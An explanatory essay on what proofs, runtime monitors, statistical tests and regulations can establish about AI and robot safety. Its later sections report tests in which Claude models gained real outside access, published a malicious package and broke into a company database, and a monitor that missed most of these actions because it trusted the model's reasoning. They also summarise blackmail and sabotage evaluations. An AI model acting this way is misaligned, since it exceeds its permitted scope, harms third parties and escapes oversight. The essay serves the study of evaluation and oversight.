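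A crude separator can exclude many safe systems. Pérez-Acle examined all models of a certain simple type with three, four and five states. The list for safety contained the models in which the forbidden action appears nowhere. It included no unsafe models, but the share of safe models it covered fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five. For confidentiality, a list of models that publish nothing covered 35.3 per cent of the compliant models at three states and 10.9 per cent at five.

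The safety list omits safe models that contain the forbidden action only in states they never reach, and larger models can have more such states. An algorithm that follows the transitions between states would classify all these models correctly, so the omissions occur because the list is crude, not because the problem is undecidable. For the response property, an equally simple list of models without loops was exact.

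### Checkers, proofs and execution limits in use

Linux contains a well-known separator, the eBPF verifier. eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash the machine or read private data. Before a program is loaded, the verifier checks its possible paths and tracks the values each variable could have. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is permitted and that the program will finish. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite safe programs before the verifier accepts them. The verifier has also had bugs that let unsafe programs through, so its soundness in practice depends on its own code being correct.

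George Necula and Peter Lee developed another approach, proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends each program with a proof that it meets the policy. The recipient checks the proof against the program that arrived. If somebody altered the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still meets the policy. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipient does not have to trust the producer. As with any sound set of rules, some safe programs cannot be certified this way.

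When a program's execution is limited, a checker only has to determine whether the program does something forbidden within that limit. This is decidable, although an always-correct checker may need about as long as the program takes to run. Ethereum, a network that runs programs on a shared ledger, sets such a limit by charging a fee in units of "gas" for each instruction and stopping a program when its gas runs out. The limit guarantees that the program stops, but the program can still do harm before then.

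### Blocking an action when the system issues it

A monitor can enforce requirements that no checker can decide in advance. Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Fred Schneider compared the two approaches in 2006. As Pérez-Acle summarises their results, a checker that must finish before the program runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies. Monitors can enforce only policies whose violations are confirmable, but this class is larger and includes the zone rule, which is undecidable for robots with unlimited memory. The monitor only has to detect a forbidden action in the current run. A hospital that cannot certify a robot's program may therefore still be able to certify the robot together with its monitor.

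For software agents that use tools, Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what such a monitor can do. Ray's monitor is a gate that sees the record of past actions and the action that the agent proposes. It can allow the action, block it or substitute another. Ray requires two things of it:

1. Whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never violate the policy.
2. As long as the agent's proposals comply, the gate changes nothing.

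The second condition excludes a gate that blocks everything. If a policy permits at least one run, an algorithm can meet both conditions exactly when the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can decide whether any given record still complies. The gate enforces such a policy by checking whether the record would still comply after the proposed action, and blocking the action if it would not.

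Ray's main example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three policies. It must not send any recipient more than a set amount of money in a day, send anything after the user withdraws permission, or email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. To enforce the spending limit, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. To enforce the second policy, it only has to record whether the user has withdrawn permission. The third policy requires checking whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible classifier can do.

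With a fallible classifier, the gate has to trade missed violations against unnecessary blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the lowest possible rate of unnecessary blocks for any tolerated rate of misses. Combining filters that all use the same information cannot lower that rate further. This calculation assumes that blocking does not affect what happens next. A real agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, so error rates measured without the gate may not hold once it is in place.

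Gates cannot enforce liveness properties. Ray gives the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has no way to check whether the confirmation will come, and it cannot reverse the payment later. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but some actions cannot be delayed.

A monitor that can only block actions also cannot enforce deadlines. "Answer within ten minutes" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing or make a robot answer. Ray's theorem covers policies about actions that the monitor can prevent. To enforce the deadline, the hospital needs a backup that does the work itself, such as a second robot.

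### Proofs about working software

A monitor or proof checker is also a program, and its guarantee fails if it contains an error. Proofs about ordinary software therefore matter for AI systems even when nobody can prove anything about the AI model inside.

The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009 its developers finished proving that its C code behaves as specified. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and produced 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The original proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, were correct.

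AI has since greatly reduced the human effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for errors by running programs on many automatically generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

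EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that each of 239 entry points, which are small test programs that call a library, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs hold for inputs below 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

The proofs cover only inputs below the size limit, so a program could still crash on larger ones. They cover every input below the limit, which no test could do because there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ of them. The proofs do not establish that a library computes the right answer, and a library could be unsafe when a program calls it in a way that the test programs do not.

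RISC-V has a relatively simple instruction set. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a computer-checked proof for the much more common x86 processors. The proof covers the behaviour of a Linux process running a complete program, including the standard C library. The project combined leading AI models with guidance from human experts.

A small program can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. The errors found in Lean in 2026 show that it is easier to get an invalid proof past the checker than Kleppmann (2025) suggests in *Prediction*, which calls it virtually impossible.

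As proofs become easier to produce, it becomes more important to know exactly what they prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of a software toolkit, mostly in Lean. This led to 16 sets of corrections for real errors. Tolmach and Klaus call it an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that a proof about a formal description is not automatically a proof about the code. Claude could have described the toolkit wrongly, or proved something that does not matter. The library proofs largely avoid the first problem because they start from the compiled code, although the model of the processor could still be wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with this label can still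 have bugs.

### A robot with verified ethical reasoning

Engineers have also verified part of a physical robot's controller. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require it to keep humans from harm, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. They chose the laws as a familiar example rather than a serious code of ethics.

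The robot worked in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with a second robot playing a human. About once a second, it simulated its available tasks. If all of them would let the "human" come too close to danger, it also generated three places where it could intercept the "human". A decision module then compared the simulated outcomes and chose a task. In the demonstrations, the robot intercepted the "human" even when this put the robot in danger or meant ignoring an order.

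The proofs cover only the decision module. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had to rebuild an earlier engine of this kind by hand before they could verify it, which left room for differences between the two versions. Bremner and colleagues instead wrote software that translates the robot's Python rules automatically. A model checker then tried every possible combination of results from the comparisons between tasks.

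With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and the checker verified each law in under a minute. With three tasks, the checker had not finished after a week, and Bremner and colleagues stopped it. They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if the first task is safer than the second and the second is safer than the third, the first is safer than the third. This reduced the three-task model to about 1.7 million states, and verifying each law took between 64 and 76 hours. The assumption also removed a fault, since without it the comparisons could form a cycle and the module would choose no task.

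The result for the first law is that the module never picks a task that puts the human in significant danger if it calculates that another is safer. Those calculations come from the simulation, which assumes that people walk in straight lines towards some object in the room. A person who turns round may therefore come to harm even though the module has made no mistake. Bremner and colleagues accept this, and write that in an unpredictable world one can show that the robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

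### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from the robot's reasoning to its effects on the world. David Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
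- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the hospital, the world model would describe how the robot moves and brakes, how accurate its sensors are and how people might behave. The specification could be the zone rule. The guarantee could be a proof that the robot never violates the rule, or that the chance of a violation is below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component from weak to strong, so that a developer can improve the components one at a time. They expect AI to help write the models and proofs, and they want people to be able to inspect both.

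They justify the programme by arguing that testing alone is not enough for systems whose failures would be catastrophic. Modest versions already exist. Ray counts many current guards for software agents as instances of the programme, because each combines a policy language with a checker.

### The gap between model and world

The main objection is that a proof applies to a model, whereas people want safety in the real world. David Jilk argued in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) that a system's outcomes in the physical world cannot be validated with certainty. Jilk also criticised designs that verify only a decision layer, because they confuse what a system intends with what it does. The proofs about Asimov's laws have this limit. Andrew Dickson argued similarly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while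 the most worrying threats from AI involve things like human biology, which are too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough to apply it.

A small calculation shows what this means for the zone rule. Suppose that the hospital's robot travels at up to 1 metre per second and that a gate checks its distance from the zone ten times a second. The world model assumes that the sensors are accurate to within 5 centimetres and that the robot can stop within 20. Between two checks it moves at most 10 centimetres. If the gate stops the robot whenever the measured distance is less than

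$$5 + 10 + 20 = 35 \text{ centimetres},$$

the robot provably never crosses the line. If somebody then mops the floor and the stopping distance doubles to 40 centimetres, the robot can slide 20 centimetres into the zone. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises has become false.

One reply from supporters of verification is that a world model only has to include what will happen among the possibilities it allows, not predict it. The hospital can assume from the start that the robot may take up to 40 centimetres to stop, and set the margin at 55. The proof then covers both wet and dry floors without a model of when they are mopped. The drawback is that the robot stays further from the zone than it usually needs to.

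A monitor can also check the assumptions while the system is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns one written set of assumptions into both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the deployed robot. When the monitor detects that an assumption does not hold, the robot can react, for example by slowing down. This does not help if the first sign of a false assumption is an accident.

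A third reply is to limit what the machine can physically do. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that hold whatever the software does. If the motor cannot drive the robot faster than walking pace, the top speed in the calculation no longer depends on millions of lines of code. It still depends on the motor, which can fail, but engineers have long experience estimating how often motors fail.

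These replies work well for the zone rule because a few measurable quantities determine whether the robot obeys it. Jilk and Dickson are right that a proof does not provide certainty about the world, but neither do the calculations behind a bridge. The proof reduces the question of whether the robot is safe to a short list of premises about brakes and sensors, which engineers can test separately.

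The objection is much stronger when no one can write an adequate model or specification. Suppose the hospital requires that its robot's medical advice never harm a patient. The world model would have to describe how each patient's body responds to treatment and whether the patient follows the advice. If the model instead assumed the worst in every case, no advice would meet the requirement.

In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) favour explicit rules in limited settings because engineers can verify them before the system is used. But they note that a machine can implement an abstract ethical guideline only in a reduced form, with one interpretation, preferably a clear one. A proof that the system meets its specification would then cover only that interpretation of the guideline.

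Young goes further and argues that no finite specification can capture harm completely. Let $O$ stand for what is really harmful and $I$ for the specification. If there is any uncertainty about $O$, Young holds, the information that $I$ gives about $O$ must be less than the total:

$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

Here $H(O)$ measures the uncertainty about $O$, and $I(O;I)$ measures how much of it the specification removes. Uncertainty about $O$ does not by itself imply the strict inequality. A coin toss is uncertain beforehand, but a note that correctly records the result removes all the uncertainty, so the two sides are equal. The strict inequality also requires that the specification does not determine what is harmful. That premise is plausible for harm in general, but the argument was supposed to establish it. It is false for "do not cross this line", which a finite specification captures completely.

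A robot that gives bad medical advice can cause harm without moving, so hardware limits are not enough to close this gap. The hospital can instead allow the robot to send suggestions only to a doctor, and use a gate to enforce the rule that no prescription reaches a patient without the doctor's signature. This rule is a safety property, and the gate can check it without evaluating the advice. A proof that the gate works does not show that the doctor will notice a bad suggestion.

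## What test results and certificates can claim

A hospital can count how often its doctors miss a bad suggestion and how often its robot takes medicine to the wrong patient. These counts support statistical claims about the share of runs that go wrong under stated conditions. Such claims do not provide certainty about every possible run, but they require no proof and no access to the program, and the undecidability theorems do not rule them out. For example, each robot has some definite chance of entering the marked zone during its first eight-hour shift, and the hospital can estimate that chance by running such shifts.

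### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose the robot makes $n$ deliveries without an error. If each delivery goes wrong with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, one sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

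The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about $-3$. After 1,000 clean deliveries, the hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.3 per cent of deliveries go wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 10 per cent, and the exact limit is 9.5 per cent.

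"95 per cent confidence" means that a robot with an error rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the limit. If 100 manufacturers submit robots whose error rates are just above the limit, about five will pass. A manufacturer who may repeat the test with such a robot has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, so a test result means little unless one knows how many attempts came before it.

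If one delivery in the series goes wrong, the limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. By the same reasoning, after $t$ hours without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is about $3/t$ per hour.

### One failure in a billion hours

Critical equipment in civil aircraft is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is reasonable. At that rate, a given critical system has a probability of about 0.1 of ever failing catastrophically in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

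To demonstrate this rate by testing, one would need

$$t = \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3\times10^{9} \text{ hours}$$

without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion in 1993 for a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a system that just met it would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the wait would still be 114 years.

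Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten the testing. One is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the ten-hour requirement. However, the remaining bugs cause failures ever more rarely, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of them.

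The other way is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version is wrong once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two of them are wrong together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently, using 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. The same problem probably arises when several language models check one another, because they are trained on much of the same text.

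Nor can confidence from other sources easily fill the gap. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer should conclude who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

so the odds are only even that the system will last as long again. An observer who ends up confident of a million hours after testing for a thousand must have been nearly that confident before the test began. A manufacturer's good record helps less than one might expect. After ten successful products out of ten, the corresponding formula still leaves a chance of 1 in 12 that the next one will fail to meet its requirement.

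In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. How much one can claim depends on the system and the evidence available. Fast computers can now simulate far more operation than testers could once observe, but the simulator and the program that judges the results may be wrong.

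### Trials that do not resemble use

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the trials resemble deployment, that they are independent, and that the system does not change. All three assumptions can be nearly true for a machine that stamps metal plates, but each is doubtful for systems that interact, adapt and learn.

Interaction undermines the first premise because people adjust to the system. During the trial, nurses give the robot plenty of room. A month later, they have learned that it always stops, so they cut in front of it with trolleys. The hospital has measured the failure rate only for the way nurses behaved during the trial. Attackers are a harder case because the rule assumes that inputs arrive at random, while an attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail. Littlewood and Strigini note that a failure rate always belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody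 could use the results from one environment to predict the rate in another.

Two findings from 2026 show how this happens with AI systems. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

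Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. If a condition never occurs in the trials, they cannot put an upper bound on the failure rate under that condition, however many trials the system passes.

Anthropic has since built tests of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. These figures do not measure how often the models would do harm in use, because the program that runs the test tries to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often similar situations arise in deployment. In every harmful run, the model had also described at least part of its surroundings as fake, which was true.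 Anthropic describes constructing evaluations representative of deployment as an open research problem.

Developers can also make a test unrepresentative by training on it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied a test that places a model in fictional dilemmas where it can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaves well, and misconduct on the test fell from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1 per cent with more data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

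The trained model's low score correctly measures its behaviour in dilemmas of this type, but it is no longer good evidence of how the model behaves in general. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They got better results by training the model on conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. This training improved the test score as much with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and it also improved the audit results. A certifier relying on a test therefore has to know whether the developer trained on anything like it, and should keep some tests that the developer has never seen.

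### Trials that are not independent

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states that the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 clean deliveries were 100 trips along each of ten routes, and that whether a delivery succeeds depends only on the route. The hospital then has ten independent trials instead of 1,000, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 26 per cent.

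AI tests often have this structure, because testers produce thousands of prompts by rewording a few dozen. Repeated runs can also agree strongly. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 ran the same exercise four separate times and attacked the same real company each time. Four failures in one exercise are much weaker evidence of a general failure rate than four failures in four different exercises would be, and four clean runs would have been equally weak evidence of safety.

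Within a single run, the actions are even less independent. A language model's replies depend on the conversation so far, so a conversation of 500 messages is one trial, not 500. Robots that share a map or exchange messages can also all fail at once. A tester can restore independence by treating each whole run or whole fleet as one trial and starting each trial afresh, but this reduces $n$, sometimes drastically.

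The length of each trial also matters. A thousand robots that each run for one day accumulate as many hours as one robot running for almost three years, and the formula for rates per hour gives the same result for both. That is correct only if the failure rate is constant. If a fault appears only when a robot's memory fills up after a month, the one-day trials will never reveal it. The hospital can use these trials to support a claim about a robot's first day, but it needs longer trials to support one about the first year.

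### Systems that change

Butler and Finelli observe in a footnote that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for every moment of interest, which takes even more testing. Software companies and learning systems both cause such changes, and so can repairs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, with no limit on how much worse, so strictly speaking testers have to restart their count of failure-free hours from zero after each repair.

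This limit is severe for a system updated every night. A fleet of 100 robots running around the clock accumulates 2,400 hours of operation between updates. If nothing goes wrong, the hospital can conclude only that the failure rate of that version was at most one in 800 hours, which would mean three failures a day across the fleet. Evidence from earlier versions is relevant only if there is reason to think the update did not affect the property in question, such as a proof about the changed part of the program.

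AI developers face the same problem during training. In its work on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The rule can apply to a robot that learns. Because a system includes its memory, the hospital can treat the robot and everything it will learn as one system, and count its first full year after installation as one trial. If 300 robots each complete that year without a failure, the hospital can claim with the usual confidence that at most 1 per cent of such years include a failure. This claim covers learning because the trials included it. It applies to the next robot only if that robot's experiences resemble those of the tested robots, and it does not cover a second year or a new version of the learning program.

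### How regulators approve driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles combine all these difficulties, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for them. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Inspectors audit the manufacturer's procedures for managing safety, the vehicle records safety data, and the manufacturer must keep reporting on the vehicle's performance after approval.

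The rules emphasise a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They do not set a single figure that every vehicle must reach. When Japan's representative presented the drafts in March, he or she explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

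In the European Union (EU), *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An approval covers the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. An identification number ties the approval to the relevant software.

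An annex to the regulation, as adopted in 2022, mentions one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would have to run the same software for more than eight years. Nobody will wait that long before approval, so the manufacturer has to argue from simulations and less serious incidents, and the rest of the evidence has to come from monitoring after approval. This is reasonable as long as regulators treat the approval as provisional.

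### Rules for learning after approval

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For many uses, including recruitment, providers do this assessment themselves. In other cases an independent body does it and issues a certificate valid for at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

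These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws cover.

The Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Providers must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system learns from data that its own biased outputs have influenced.

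The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that contain AI. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the planned changes, the procedure for developing and testing each one, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals provided that accuracy on a fixed set of test cases stays above a stated level. A significant change outside the plan generally requires a new application.

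European aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers freeze before approval, which excludes learning during operation. The manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground with new data and seek approval for the new version.

All three approaches separate what may change from how well the system works today. Charisi and colleagues describe the technical basis for this for robots with explicit ethical rules. If the robot can learn only certain parameters, the designers can check before use that no setting of them violates the rules. A plan for retraining a neural network usually offers much less assurance. It specifies the test each new version has to pass, but a version that passes may still have become worse at something the test leaves out.

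### Do any of these rules demand the impossible?

Each of these rules requires the maker of a particular system to provide evidence about that system, and the authority may refuse approval when the evidence is weak. None requires an algorithm that correctly judges every system in a broad class, which is what the theorems rule out. The rules also do not require certainty about every run. Under the AI Act, providers test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The comparison with human drivers also allows for some accidents.

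The provision on planned changes comes closest to a theoretical limit. A provider cannot describe in advance how an agent will change if the agent may rewrite itself without restriction, and no general method can predict whether its next version will comply. Under the law, the provider must either limit what the system can become or have it assessed again, and need not make such a prediction. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so providers cannot be sure how the Act applies to an agent whose weights stay fixed while it writes notes to a file.

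Some requirements are also unverifiable in practice, although no theorem rules out verifying them, and aviation is the clearest example. According to Littlewood and Strigini, regulators in the 1990s required a very low probability of failure that nobody could demonstrate, so they accepted other, insufficient evidence, typically that the programmers had followed good practice. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that the pattern had spread. The requirement for the emergency protection system of a proposed British nuclear power station was one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than for an earlier station. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, even though it states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

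Some engineers respond that probabilities make no sense for design faults and that regulators should ask only for better practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that deciding which practices are better requires asking which lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities. They seem right. Good practice may well produce software that fails less than once in a billion hours, and airliners have a very good record. But a certificate that implies this failure rate when it reports only the practice goes beyond its evidence. Littlewood and Strigini propose stating a level of confidence with every reliability claim. If the evidence supports only a modest claim, the authority can refuse approval or openly accept the higher risk, which is a political rather than a technical decision.

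### What an honest certificate states

If a robot is certified only as "safe", readers have to guess which runs the claim covers and what evidence supports it. The table shows what the hospital's certificate could state instead, combining a proof about a gate that stops the robot near the marked zone with a test of the robot's deliveries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The robot never crosses the line around the scanner room. It rarely delivers medicine to the wrong patient. |
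| Version | Digital fingerprints of the program, the network's weights and the gate, with a list of what the robot may learn |
| Environment | The ground floor of one hospital, with a stopping distance of at most 40 centimetres and trained staff |
| Method | For the line, a computer-checked proof about the gate. For deliveries, 3,000 trips drawn at random from the hospital's records, at the first attempt, none of them available to the manufacturer. |
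| Remaining risk | For the line, a false assumption about the brakes, sensors or map. For deliveries, up to 1 error in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. |
| Expiry | After one year, or at once if anybody makes a change that is not on the list |
| Monitoring | Who checks the deliveries, who receives the reports, and what leads to suspension |

The two properties need separate entries because one has been proved and the other only tested, and a test supports only a claim about a proportion of deliveries. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means one wrong delivery every ten days on average. A hospital that considers this too many should not accept the certificate, even though the robot has never made a mistake.

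When there is little evidence about a system, the length of its test can determine when its certificate expires. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer without prior knowledge can be 90 per cent sure of a further period without failure only if that period is at most a ninth of the failure-free time already observed. A robot that had run for 900 hours without failure would receive a certificate for 100 hours. If it completed those without failure too, the next certificate would last 111 hours. This schedule is slow, but it lets a hospital start by having the robot deliver bed linen and move on to medicine as the evidence grows.

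Monitoring supplies that evidence. After a year with the same version and no recorded errors, the hospital in the table would have 39,500 deliveries, and the limit on the error rate would fall to about 1 in 13,000. This assumes that somebody notices every error. If staff detect only half of them, the limit is twice as high. An automatic monitor can detect far fewer. In Anthropic's incidents, one that reviews records after the fact would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A certificate that relies on monitoring should therefore state how often the monitor misses failures and how that rate was measured.

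The certificate should also fix the conditions for suspension before the robot starts work, when nobody yet has a reason to explain errors away. A robot at the certified limit would be expected to make one wrong delivery in its first 1,000. If the robot met that limit, it would make four or more less than 2 per cent of the time, so the hospital could agree to suspend it if it makes a fourth.
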